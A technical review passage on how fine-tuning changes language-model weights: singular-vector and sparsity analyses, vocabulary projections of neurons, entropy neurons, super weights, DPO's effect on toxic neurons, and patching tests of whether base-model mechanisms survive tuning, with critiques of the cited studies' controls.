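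He and Cao interpret the scaling as a temperature control. Attention scores depend on a product of two weight matrices, so if nothing else changes, multiplying both by 0.9 multiplies the scores by 0.81 and spreads attention more evenly over the tokens. But He and Cao also find that post-training rescaled the normalisation weights, which set the size of the input to these matrices, by amounts that vary from layer to layer, so the net effect on attention could be smaller or larger.

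### Swapping the parts between models

He and Cao also tested their description by rebuilding the tuned weights from parts of the two models. In the replacement test, they kept the tuned model's singular vectors but replaced its singular values with the base model's, multiplied by the factors in the table, rounded to one decimal. In the ablation test, they changed only the attention matrices, keeping each matrix's tuned left vectors but replacing its right vectors with the base model's. In the restoration test, they rotated those base vectors by $Q_U$, the rotation measured on the left side. The scores are percentages of correct answers for the models derived from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. GSM8K and MATH-500 test mathematics, MMLU tests general knowledge, and GPQA tests hard science questions.

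| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, unmodified | 85.1 | 65.5 | 48.0 | 30.4 |
| Instruct, replacement | 85.6 | 61.7 | 49.5 | 26.0 |
| Instruct, ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instruct, restoration | 84.5 | 66.2 | 41.3 | 27.7 |
| Reasoning, unmodified | 62.9 | 32.7 | 25.0 | 7.0 |
| Reasoning, replacement | 69.5 | 41.5 | 35.5 | 9.5 |
| Reasoning, ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
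| Reasoning, restoration | 61.5 | 30.9 | 29.0 | 6.8 |

The instruct model's GSM8K results support He and Cao most clearly, but replacement lowered that model's scores by about four points on both MATH-500 and GPQA, and restoration lowered its MMLU score by almost seven. Replacement raised the reasoning model's scores by up to ten points, so the modified model was not equivalent to the original.

A limit on output length probably explains part of that gain. He and Cao stopped every answer at 1,024 tokens, and the unmodified reasoning model averaged 912 on MATH-500. It scored 7% on GPQA, where guessing among four options would give 25%, so many of its answers must not have been in a usable form. After replacement, its answers on GSM8K averaged 427 tokens instead of 540, and shorter answers are more likely to finish within the limit.

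As a control for the replacement test, He and Cao inserted the singular values of Qwen2.5-1.5B. All scores fell to zero, and they conclude that the model depends on the distribution of singular values established by pre-training. But the inserted values were also smaller overall, averaging 63% to 73% of the mathematics model's values, and He and Cao then multiplied them by the same factor of 0.9. The control model's weights were therefore about a third too small in every layer, which could be enough to break it. Rescaling the inserted values to the right total size would have separated the two explanations.

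The perturbation argument predicts this ablation result for any small update. Neighbouring singular vectors have mixed freely on both the left and the right, so combining the new left vectors with the old right ones connects inputs to the wrong outputs. The resulting matrix is far from both the base matrix and the tuned one. The same ablation should also cause a collapse after a random update.

Restoration then largely reverses the damage, because it nearly rebuilds the tuned matrix. Substituting the definitions gives

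$$W_{\text{restored}}=U'\Sigma'(VQ_U)^{\top},\qquad W_{\text{tuned}}=U'\Sigma'(VQ_V)^{\top},$$

and these are almost equal whenever $Q_U\approx Q_V$. For a random update, the first-order formulas put the distance between the two matrices at 0.7 to 1 times the norm of $\Delta W$. That is a small distance compared with $W$, but it is about as large as the distance from the tuned matrix to the base one. So the test needs a simpler comparison: put the base model's attention matrices, multiplied by 0.9, into the instruct model and leave everything else tuned. If that model also scored about 85 on GSM8K, the restoration score would show only that these questions don't require the tuned attention weights.

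He and Cao tried other versions of the restoration, and the outcome depended on the part of the network. When they changed the feed-forward matrices of the instruct model and rebuilt the left vectors from the right ones, GSM8K fell to 61.5. Rebuilding the right vectors from the left ones kept it at 84.5. In the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, the left-from-right version collapsed completely. In the 1.5-billion-parameter one, the right-from-left version raised MATH-500 from 32.7 to 56.5, again with shorter answers. (For the attention matrices, the main text and the appendix disagree on which side the scores in the table belong to. The other side scored 84.0 on GSM8K, so little depends on it.)

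Anyone repeating this analysis on another pair can add the missing control with little compute. Shuffling the entries of each $\Delta W$ and adding the result to the base matrix preserves the sizes of the changes but destroys their arrangement. Any pattern that appears in both the real pair and the shuffled one results from the size of the changes.

### How many directions the change needs

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) computed the rank of $\Delta W$ for four models after preference training or reinforcement learning. It was between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum, and they conclude that the updates span almost the full space. This is weaker evidence than it looks because rank counts a negligible singular value the same as a dominant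 one, and rounding errors in the stored weights can by themselves make nearly every singular value nonzero. Either the stable rank or the share of the squared norm in the top few singular values would show whether the change is concentrated.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) forces the update to have a low rank by freezing $W$ and training two thin matrices whose product is $\Delta W=BA$. At rank 16, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix then has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a report by Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab in which LoRA matched full training in reinforcement learning even at rank 1. This is compatible with the nearly full rank that Mukherjee and colleagues measured, because LoRA's success shows that a low-rank change is sufficient for the task, and full training isn't constrained to find one. Since the two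 methods can change the weights differently, an interpretability result on a LoRA-tuned model may not hold for a fully tuned one, even if both score the same.

BitDelta (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compresses an update by keeping only the sign of each entry of $\Delta W$ and one common size per matrix, which it then adjusts so that the compressed model's outputs match the original's. Supervised chat models of that time performed nearly as well after this compression. If the entries of $\Delta W$ follow a normal distribution, keeping only the signs loses 36% of the squared norm. In the example at the start of this section, the lost part would have a norm of about 1.0. If it were scattered at random, it would change the output for any input of length 1 by at most 0.03. The model can thus tolerate a large error in $\Delta W$ as long as the error is spread out, so an analysis that depends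 on the exact value of individual entries is probably measuring something the model doesn't use.

The directions of the change matter as well as their number. Zhu and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning alters the weights that contribute most to the largest singular directions, whereas reinforcement learning avoids those weights and rotates the leading directions less. He and Cao found little rotation of the leading vectors even after supervised fine-tuning, and suggest that these vectors are not its main target. The perturbation formula may reconcile the two findings. A leading vector whose singular value is well separated from the others rotates little even when the update acts on it directly, so its stability is weak evidence that training did not target it. The two papers also make different comparisons. Zhu and colleagues compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning,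 while He and Cao compare it with a change of pre-trained model, and nearly any fine-tuning preserves the spectrum by that standard.

In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) studied models tuned for medicine, comparing the directions of the weight updates with those already in the weights. They found that tuning mostly added new directions to the feed-forward layers and amplified existing ones in the attention heads. "New" is a matter of degree here, because a full-rank matrix can already produce output in every direction, though only weakly in some.

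Tanwar and colleagues also removed the learned update directions and measured accuracy on medical questions. Average accuracy fell from 72.4 to 25.3 for a model built on Llama-3-8B, from 80.2 to 74.4 for one built on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 79.3 to 78.9 for one built on Phi-3.5. The weights of all these models had a high cosine similarity to those of their parent models. The Phi model started from an instruct model, so it could still follow instructions after losing its medical tuning. This probably explains much of the difference from the Llama model. A large drop in such a test may therefore reflect lost instruction following more than lost medical knowledge.

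### Whether the change is sparse

A weight change is sparse if most weights stay exactly the same. Sparsity is independent of rank, so a rank-1 update can alter every entry, and an update that alters a random 5% of the entries usually has full rank. Mukherjee and colleagues compared public checkpoints from before and after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning left 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged, while preference training and reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% unchanged. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model for over 8,000 steps, and 86% of its weights stayed the same.

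The training data affected how many weights changed more than the algorithm did. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned a model on selected samples of its own output, 91% of the weights stayed the same, even though they used ordinary supervised training. When the data for DPO were unlike anything the model would have produced, only about 7% of the weights stayed the same. Their explanation is that a model needs little change to learn text to which it already assigns a high probability.

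They counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than $10^{-5}$, and for some models the results depended heavily on this tolerance. In one model with preference training, 96% of weights counted as unchanged at that tolerance, but 72% did at $10^{-8}$. Zhu and colleagues instead checked whether the stored number had changed at all. They found 0.6% to 18.8% of weights unchanged after supervised training and 36% to 92% after reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning still left more weights unchanged, though the figures were less extreme.

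Most of the contrast comes from how computers store the weights. The usual format, bfloat16, keeps about three significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a change is visible only when it exceeds about 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is 0.00008, while a typical learning rate in reinforcement learning is 0.000003, so rounding usually hides a single step. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, the sparsity largely disappeared. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) measured updates to Qwen3-30B-A3B in five reinforcement learning setups and found that sparsity was weak in 32-bit precision, strong in bfloat16 and strongest in an 8-bit format.

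This makes the unchanged share largely another measure of size. If the weights and their changes follow independent normal distributions and the relative change is $r$, the expected share is

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{1}{256\,r}\right).$$

A change of 2% leaves about 12% of the stored weights the same, a change of 0.2% leaves 70%, and a change of 0.1% leaves 84%. These figures cover most of the range that Mukherjee and colleagues reported for the two kinds of training. For the Tülu 3 version of Llama-3.1-8B, the formula implies that instruction tuning changed the weights by roughly 3% and that the DPO stage after it changed them by between 0.1% and 0.2%. Comparing that model's base and final weights would therefore mostly measure instruction tuning, even though DPO may have changed its behaviour a good deal.

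Mukherjee and colleagues also argue that training selects a consistent subnetwork. In two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed, 60.5% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. But both runs started from the same weights, and rounding is less likely to erase an update to a small weight than to a large one. Under the same normal assumptions, rounding alone would produce an overlap of about 63%.

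In another experiment, they trained only the weights that had changed in a first run and froze the rest. The new model matched or exceeded the first one's benchmark scores, and every weight in the two models agreed to within $10^{-4}$. That tolerance is too loose for such a small update. If the whole update moved a typical weight by 0.00004, as a 0.2% change would, nearly all the weights would be within $10^{-4}$ of the first model's even before the second run. The benchmark scores are better evidence that the frozen weights didn't need training.

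Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding exaggerates the sparsity but maintain that reinforcement learning favours particular regions of each matrix. Across five runs from the same starting model, the sets of changed weights in one layer's query matrix had an average overlap of 0.58 (shared weights divided by all weights that changed in either run), against 0.43 by chance. Rounding would account for about 0.55 of this. Their maps of the changes are stronger evidence. The changes formed stripes along whole rows or columns, in the same places in all five runs, and in a run they followed over time the stripes appeared early and persisted. Rounding could produce such stripes only if the weights in those rows and columns were already unusually small, which one can check in the base model.

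Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changed weights were spread fairly evenly over nearly all layers and matrices. If 80% of the weights are unchanged, a neuron with 4,096 inputs would still have about 800 altered weights, so the 80% figure does not mean that 80% of the neurons are intact.

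## Reading concepts and neurons from the weights before and after tuning

Tuning can change hundreds of a neuron's weights without changing its function much. Checking this requires a description of the neuron's function, which one common method derives from the weights, without running the model on any text.

### From a weight vector to a list of words

Each neuron in a feed-forward network has a key vector $k_i$, which determines the inputs that activate it, and a value vector $v_i$, which it adds to the residual stream. With $\varphi$ for the nonlinear function, the layer computes

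$$\text{FFN}(x)=\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=\varphi(x\cdot k_i).$$

Newer models such as Llama compute the activation $m_i$ from two vectors instead of one, but the value vector plays the same part.

The model scores a word $w$ by taking the dot product of the final residual stream and the word's output embedding $e_w$. Adding $m_i v_i$ to the stream therefore multiplies the word's probability, before normalization, by $\exp(m_i\,e_w\cdot v_i)$. The product $e_w\cdot v_i$ doesn't depend on the input. Projecting a neuron onto the vocabulary means computing this product for every word and listing the words with the highest values.

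Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, read concepts from individual neurons in GPT-2 medium, a base model from 2019. The top words for one neuron in layer 12 included "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and those for one in layer 16 included "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward". To test such a reading causally, they took a value vector from layer 19 whose top words were mostly swearwords and subtracted it from the residual stream at the last layer. The most likely next word after "Holy" changed from a swearword to "Cow". On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.305.

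The projection leaves out all the later layers and the final normalisation, so it is most direct for neurons near the output. Even a random vector has 15 top-ranked words, so a list of words isn't by itself evidence of a concept. The lists above are clean partly because Lee and colleagues searched for value vectors that pointed the same way as a toxicity probe. Neurons picked without such a search often give mixed lists. A model seems to represent many more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron contributes to several concepts and each concept involves several neurons.

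Principal component analysis is one way around this. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, a study presented at NAACL 2024 by a different group from the one behind *Shadow-FT*, stacked a layer's value vectors into a matrix, subtracted the mean of each column to get $\tilde W$, and solved

$$CV=V\Lambda,\qquad C=\tilde W^{\top}\tilde W.$$

The first column of $V$ is the direction along which the value vectors vary most, and each later column is the direction of most remaining variation. If many neurons share a concept, their value vectors should have a common part in that concept's direction, while their unrelated parts should partly cancel. Projecting the columns of $V$ onto the vocabulary should therefore give cleaner lists than projecting single neurons. For example, one component in the last layer of a tuned model produced "1960s", "1950s",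 "1940s" and other decades. A component can still mix several concepts, because principal components must be at right angles to one another and the directions of concepts may not be.

### How LLaMA and Mistral changed

Wu and colleagues compared two pre-trained models with their tuned versions, all from 2023. They paired LLaMA-7B with Vicuna, which outside researchers made by tuning LLaMA-7B on conversations between users and ChatGPT, and Mistral-7B with its first instruct version. They examined how prompt words influence the response, then turned to attention heads and finally to feed-forward networks.

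For the first of these, the importance of prompt word $x_n$ for response word $y_m$ is the probability that $y_m$ loses when $x_n$ is removed:

$$I_{n,m}=p(y_m\mid Z_m)-p(y_m\mid Z_{m,/n}),$$

where $Z_m$ is all the text before $y_m$, and $Z_{m,/n}$ is the same text without $x_n$. Wu and colleagues approximated this with gradients. They rescaled the values so that the most influential prompt word for each response word got a 10, rounded up, and set everything up to 7 to zero. With $S_n$ for the resulting list of scores of word $n$, its importance density is

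$$a_n=\frac{\lVert S_n\rVert_1}{\lVert S_n\rVert_4}.$$

A word with equal scores on $K$ response words and zero elsewhere has a density of $K^{3/4}$. The density is therefore high for a word that matters throughout the response and low for one that matters at a single point. (The paper describes this property the wrong way round: it gives the higher density to the word with the higher peak.)

Wu and colleagues marked the instruction sentences in each prompt by hand, normalised the density further, and averaged it over those sentences. They also judged whether each response followed the instruction.

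| Test set | LLaMA | Vicuna | Vicuna, instruction followed | Vicuna, not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 0.94 | 1.13 | 1.23 | 0.89 |
| LIMA | 1.27 | 1.56 | 1.62 | 1.28 |
| MT-Bench | 1.18 | 1.34 | 1.46 | 0.93 |

Vicuna had the higher density on all three test sets, though density varied a lot between prompts, with standard deviations of about 0.5. The gap between Vicuna's own successes and failures was larger than the gap between the models. Much of the difference between the models could therefore come from Vicuna succeeding more often, and the scores don't show whether higher density causes success. Wu and colleagues also computed each model's density on its own responses. Running both models on the same response would separate a change in how the model uses the prompt from a change in what it writes.

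The measure can also fail on individual prompts. When asked whether job creation or technological progress matters more, Vicuna just repeated variations of the question, yet the density still suggested it was following the instruction. In another case, Vicuna rewrote a sentence well, but the influential words were "The sentence you" and the template's "Input:" and "Output:", not "Rewrite".

For attention heads, Wu and colleagues read word pairs from the two matrices that determine which earlier tokens a head draws on. For each of the head's internal dimensions, they took the 100 words that most activated it in each matrix. They kept only pairs that are related according to GloVe, an older set of word embeddings. They described each head by the pairs that recurred most often across its dimensions.

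They then counted pairs containing each of 45 verbs common in instructions, such as "write" and "classify", and each of 3,000 frequent verbs. Among heads where tuning changed the count for a verb, they measured the share where it rose, with 50% meaning no overall tendency. In LLaMA's lowest eight layers, the share was 66.0% for instruction verbs and 49.6% for frequent verbs. In Mistral's, it was 68.9% and 52.7%. No higher group of layers showed a difference between the two sets of verbs with $p<0.05$ in either family, and in LLaMA's top eight layers, the share was slightly lower for instruction verbs than for frequent verbs (43.5% against 48.7%).

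This method compares a head's weights with the embeddings of raw input words, but a head in layer 25 receives vectors that 24 layers have modified. The effect appeared in the lower layers, where this comparison makes the most sense, so its absence in higher layers may be due more to the method than to the heads. The GloVe filter also removes pairs that don't look sensible, so the readability of the remaining pairs is weak evidence that heads encode word relations.

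### Testing the claim that tuning rotates knowledge

For the feed-forward networks, Wu and colleagues took the first 300 principal components of every layer and gave ChatGPT the top 15 words of each. ChatGPT named a concept or said that it couldn't. Using only the name, it then classified the concept by linguistic level and by the tasks it suited, which could be more than one. The table gives the percentage of concepts in each category.

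| Category | LLaMA | Vicuna | $p$ | Mistral | Mistral instruct | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 51.47 | 53.50 | 0.015 | 54.10 | 53.53 | 0.195 |
| Coding | 28.64 | 29.45 | 0.035 | 29.72 | 31.90 | 0.00001 |
| Mathematics | 5.04 | 5.21 | 0.519 | 4.75 | 5.31 | 0.005 |
| Translation | 26.27 | 25.30 | 0.041 | 24.07 | 23.33 | 0.235 |
| Phonology | 1.15 | 1.18 | 0.625 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.067 |
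| Morphology | 16.83 | 17.16 | 0.422 | 19.44 | 19.08 | 0.065 |
| Syntax | 7.52 | 7.16 | 0.255 | 5.20 | 5.89 | 0.145 |
| Semantics | 74.66 | 74.70 | 0.939 | 74.91 | 74.51 | 0.416 |

From this, Wu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning rotates pre-trained knowledge towards users' tasks without moving it between linguistic levels. The shifts are small, and only coding rose with $p<0.05$ in both families. Writing rose by two points in LLaMA but fell slightly in Mistral. Even the rise in coding was uneven across LLaMA's layers. After tuning, "programming" appeared more often in the concept names for layers 5–8 and 13–20, but less often in those for layers 9–12 and 21–32.

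Wu and colleagues ran the labelling five times on the same two models, so a small $p$-value means only that the difference is unlikely to be noise in ChatGPT's answers. It doesn't show that a second tuning run would give the same result, or that a random weight change of the same size would give a different one. A strict correction for the sixteen comparisons would require $p$ below about 0.003, and only coding in Mistral meets that threshold.

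ChatGPT's labels are unreliable. One list from Vicuna's last layer contained "incluyen", "soften", "shorten", "citizen", "teen" and "Karen". ChatGPT called it verbs in different languages and counted it under translation and semantics, although what the words share is the ending "-en". It labelled "compressor", "juror", "tremor", "investor" and "scissor" as occupations. Such mistakes put concepts about spelling in the semantic category. ChatGPT would make the same mistakes for the base and tuned models, which may be part of why the linguistic levels look stable. It also tended to call almost any concept suitable for writing, so Wu and colleagues split writing into three kinds and counted a concept if it matched any of them.

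The components are not very distinct either. The first 300 of LLaMA's 4,096 components account for only about 22.5% of the variance in the value vectors, and the total grows smoothly with more components. In a random matrix of the same shape (11,008 neurons by 4,096 dimensions), the first 300 would account for about 17%. Many neighbouring components therefore have nearly equal variances, so a small update easily mixes them, as it does neighbouring singular vectors. If the variances were spaced as in the random matrix, a random weight change of 2% would turn a component in the middle of the first 300 by about 25°. It would probably turn less in LLaMA, where the variances seem to be further apart.

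A different word list at position 150 is therefore poor evidence that training reorganised a concept. It would be more reliable to compare the space spanned by all 300 components before and after tuning, since mixing among those components leaves that space unchanged. The shuffled-update control from the SVD analysis would work here too, as a measure of how far the proportions move under an unstructured change of the same size.

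Wu and colleagues infer the rotation from these proportions, not from angles between the two models' components. They also don't intervene on any component, whereas Lee and colleagues intervened on value vectors. One could test whether the tuned model relies more on the components labelled as coding by removing them from both models and checking whether Vicuna's code suffers more than LLaMA's. Without such a test, the study supports a modest shift in which words the largest components promote, most clearly towards coding in Mistral, but doesn't show whether that shift has anything to do with following instructions.

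### Neurons that affect confidence

Some neurons have no useful word list because they hardly favour any word over another. Entropy neurons in the last layer, for example, change how confident the model is but barely change its ranking of words. They do this through the final normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model scores the words.

Suppose the stream has length 10 and the neuron adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it. The added vector doesn't directly change the words' scores, but it raises the total length to 14.1, so the normalisation shrinks everything else to 71% of its former size. If the model gave one word odds of 100 to 1 over another, the odds fall to about 26 to 1.

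To find these neurons, Du and colleagues compute

$$\text{LogitVar}(v)=\text{Var}_w\!\left(\frac{e_w\cdot v}{\lVert e_w\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}\right),$$

the variance, over all words in the vocabulary, of the cosine between the word's output embedding and the neuron's value vector. A low variance means that the neuron raises or lowers all words by nearly the same amount, which leaves their probabilities almost unchanged apart from the effect of normalisation. Du and colleagues took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the longest value vectors and selected the ten with the lowest variance.

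| Base model | Compared with | Shared entropy neurons, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT model | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruct model | 8 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | SFT model | 8 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Instruct model | 9 |
| Llama-2-7B | Instruct model | 9 |

Chance overlap is a weak baseline for comparing Llama-3.1-8B with its instruct version, since Wang measured a cosine above 0.999 between their weights. Two random sets of ten from the same quarter of the model's neurons would almost never share even one, but nearly any small update would leave most of the ten selected neurons in place. The one or two that dropped out may already have been close to the cut-off.

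Du and colleagues measured only the value vectors of entropy neurons, which isn't enough to support their conclusion that these neurons can't explain why base and tuned models differ in confidence. A neuron's effect is $m_i v_i$, its activation times its value vector, and tuning could change $m_i$ a great deal by changing the inputs that reach the neuron. A first check would be to record these neurons' activations in both models on identical prompts. A stronger test would be to set the activations to the base model's values inside the tuned model and see whether its confidence changes.

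### Super weights

Although some concepts are spread out, a whole model can depend on a single weight. When Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight of Llama-7B to zero in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, the model began to produce gibberish. Its average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text (the exponential of the next-token loss) rose from 5.7 to 1,211. Removing 7,000 other weights, including some larger than this one, lowered the accuracy only to 69.2%.

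The super weight is in the second matrix of an early feed-forward layer. One neuron there has an unusually large activation, which the super weight multiplies into a huge value in one coordinate of the residual stream. Later layers add to the stream without erasing that value, so it persists almost to the output. Extreme activations like this one can dominate an average used to compare two models. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the huge activation, the model recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect the model in some other way.

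A super weight can be found with a single prompt, by looking for a layer where both the input and the output of the second matrix have a spike. The position of the input spike gives the weight's column, and that of the output spike gives its row. The weight is then set to zero and the search repeated until the huge activations are mostly gone. Most models examined had no more than three super weights. In Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 and Llama-2-7B-chat, the super weights were at the same coordinates as in the base models.

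Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal in five models using published coordinates, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024, though accuracy on easy multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. They also ran 1,000 texts through OLMo-1B, and the same nine weight positions produced the largest spikes on every text.

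Removing the largest weights from five other models, including the instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, had no measurable effect. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal, but their test can't establish this because they chose the weights by size alone. Yu and colleagues had already found that a super weight need not be among the very largest, so these five models may still have super weights. Running the spike search on them would show whether they do.

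Subramanian and colleagues also trained only the largest weights and froze the rest. Training 4,096 such weights lowered OLMo-1B's accuracy on the science questions from 60.7% to 26.3%, about the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix raised accuracy to 64.2%. Most of the 4,096 large weights wouldn't count as super weights under Yu and colleagues' definition, so the result is about large weights in general. Still, it gives a reason not to look for the effects of tuning in the weights the model most depends on.

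More recent models often use a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router selects a few for each token. Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* that a handful of experts produce the extreme activations in such models. Qwen3-30B-A3B has three of these super experts among 6,144. Removing them cut its score on the GSM8K mathematics test from 89.6% to 42.4%, while removing randomly chosen experts had almost no effect. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 has ten, and removing them cut its average over five benchmarks from 75.6% to 1.8%.

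The super experts were the same in the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Mixtral-8x7B. Su and colleagues trace their importance to attention sinks, which are tokens, typically at the start of the text, that receive much of the attention regardless of their meaning. Without the super experts, the sinks collapse. The network needs these experts to process any text, so their persistence after tuning isn't evidence that concepts persist too.

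### Toxic neurons after preference training

Lee and colleagues tested whether a neuron can keep its meaning while the model stops using it. They trained GPT-2 medium with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, and its toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the cosine similarity between the old and new weights stayed above 0.99 throughout the model, including for the toxic value vectors. Projecting these vectors onto the vocabulary would have produced the same insults before and after training.

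The neurons' activations had changed instead. When the model generated text from the toxic prompts, the mean activation of the most toxic neurons dropped. Many small changes in the earlier layers together shifted the residual stream from $x$ to $x+\delta$, so a neuron's activation became

$$m_i=\varphi\big((x+\delta)\cdot k_i\big),$$

with a key vector $k_i$ that had barely moved. If $\delta$ points away from $k_i$, the neuron fires less. Lee and colleagues could also bring the toxic output back by reactivating these neurons, which is good evidence that training had bypassed the ability without removing it.

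GPT-2 medium is small and old, and it went straight from pre-training to preference training, so the experiment doesn't cover instruction tuning. The training data may also have made this outcome more likely. Lee and colleagues generated the toxic examples by pushing the model's activations along their toxicity probe, which they had also used to find the toxic neurons. The training therefore penalised text generated using the same direction they later examined.

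*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) repeated the analysis on newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and found that Lee and colleagues' account was incomplete because it considered only toxic neurons with positive activations that DPO turned down. The nonlinear functions in these models, like the one in GPT-2, also allow small negative activations, so a neuron can subtract its value vector as well as add it. Neurons therefore fall into four groups, depending on whether their value vectors point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations are positive or negative. In Llama-3.1-8B, all four groups contributed comparable shares of the reduction in toxicity, and DPO turned up the neurons that point away from toxicity. The reduction was spread over tens of thousands of neurons, so a search limited to those with toxic word lists would have missed most of it.

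## Testing whether a location or direction from the base model still works

A neuron can keep its word list after training but lose its influence, as the toxic neurons in GPT-2 medium did. To test whether a location or direction from the base model still works after tuning, an investigator has to run both models and intervene on their activations.

### The procedure

The investigator finds the location or direction separately in each model, compares the two results, and then uses each model's version on the other.

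For a location, the tool is patching. Let $h^A_{\ell,i}(s)$ be the activation of model $A$ at layer $\ell$ and token $i$ on the prompt $s$. Patching from model $A$ into model $B$ while $B$ runs on another prompt $\hat s$ means making the replacement

$$h^B_{\ell,i}(\hat s)\leftarrow h^A_{\ell,i}(s)$$

and letting $B$ finish its computation. If $A$ and $B$ are the same model, this shows which places matter. If $A$ is the base model and $B$ the tuned one, it tests forward transfer, and the reverse tests backward transfer.

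For a direction, the investigator computes the difference of means in each model, $t_A$ and $t_B$, compares the two by their cosine, and steers one model with the other's direction:

$$h^B\leftarrow h^B+\lambda t_A.$$

The same $\lambda$ can be a strong push in one model and a weak one in another, because both the directions and the activations differ in length. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, therefore add

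$$c\,\mu_B\,\frac{t_A}{\lVert t_A\rVert},$$

where $\mu_B$ is the average length of the receiving model's activations at that layer. The constant $c$ then gives the size of the push as a fraction of a typical activation.

A transfer result only makes sense next to the result for the tuned model's own version. With $E$ for whatever score the experiment uses and $E_0$ for the tuned model's score without intervention, the share of the effect that transfers is

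$$R=\frac{E_{\text{base}\to\text{tuned}}-E_0}{E_{\text{tuned}\to\text{tuned}}-E_0}.$$

A ratio near 1 means that the base model's location or direction works as well as the tuned model's own. The ratio is unreliable if the tuned model's own location or direction has little effect. Testing a random vector of the same length also helps, since a strong enough push in any direction changes the output.

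### Where the models look up facts

Du and colleagues ran Marks and Tegmark's patching test on pairs of statements that differ only in their subject. Each prompt began with four worked examples, two true and two false. To find the influential locations, they averaged the patched model's log-odds of "TRUE" against "FALSE" over many pairs. This requires tokens to align across statements, so the city statements, for example, include only cities with three-token names and countries with one-token names. That left 238 pairs for Llama-3.1-8B.

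Across seven datasets, the Llama base model's map had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the map of Meta's instruct model, and of at least about 0.98 with the map of the Tülu 3 SFT model. One of the datasets consists of facts that GPT-4o extracted from the tuning data, and the correlations there were above 0.996, so the match isn't limited to facts that tuning didn't cover. The Mistral-7B-v0.3 family gave similar figures except on negated statements about Spanish words, where the correlation between the maps of the base model and its SFT version was −0.08. The SFT model could hardly do this task and gave "TRUE" an average probability of 78% on false statements. When a model already answers "TRUE", nearly any patch appears to work, so an investigator should check that both models can do the task before comparing their maps.

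Highly correlated maps can also differ at individual locations. Du and colleagues divided the range of each map into 20 equal steps and set values in the lower ten to zero, which removes differences among the weaker locations. For statements of the form "x is smaller than y", the Llama base and instruct maps still differed by 0.5 at one location, on a scale from 0 to 1, although their overall correlation was 0.98.

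Two models could also have similar maps just because any transformer has to do something similar to answer these questions. It must combine the city with the country and move the result to the end of the prompt, where it writes the answer. Comparing Llama with Mistral would show how much similarity to expect from this alone, because developers pre-trained the two separately, both have 32 layers, and the city statements have the same token pattern in both.

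Patching between the models is a harder test, because the receiving model has to be able to use the other model's activation. Patching from the base model into the tuned model almost always worked, while patching in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that the tuned models kept the base model's representations of facts and added new ones. But the difference could also come from the receiving model. If the tuned model answers more decisively, the same information will shift its log-odds more than the base model's. Dividing the effect of each patch between models by the effect of a patch from the receiving model's own run, as in the ratio $R$, would correct for this. The paper shows the results only as heatmaps, so the size of the failures is hard to judge.

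### Testing a whole circuit

A circuit is a set of components that pass information to one another to perform a task. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) found one in LLaMA-7B and tested it in Vicuna and in Goat and FLoat, two versions of LLaMA-7B tuned on arithmetic. Goat was tuned with LoRA and FLoat without it.

The task is to keep track of objects in boxes. A prompt lists the object in each of seven boxes, such as the apple in box F and the computer in box Q, and ends with "Box F contains the". The model should continue with "apple". Picking one of the seven objects at random would be right 14% of the time.

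Prakash and colleagues used path patching, which replaces what one attention head passes to another with the value from a scrambled prompt. If the correct answer's probability drops from $p_{\text{org}}$ to $p_{\text{patch}}$, the connection gets the score

$$\frac{p_{\text{patch}}-p_{\text{org}}}{p_{\text{org}}},$$

and the most negative scores mark the most important connections. Working backwards from the output, they found four groups of heads. One group collects information at the first mention of the box's label, "F", and another picks it up at the second mention. A third group carries it to the last token, and the final group uses it to attend to "apple" and copy it. Removing heads that contributed less than 1% left 72.

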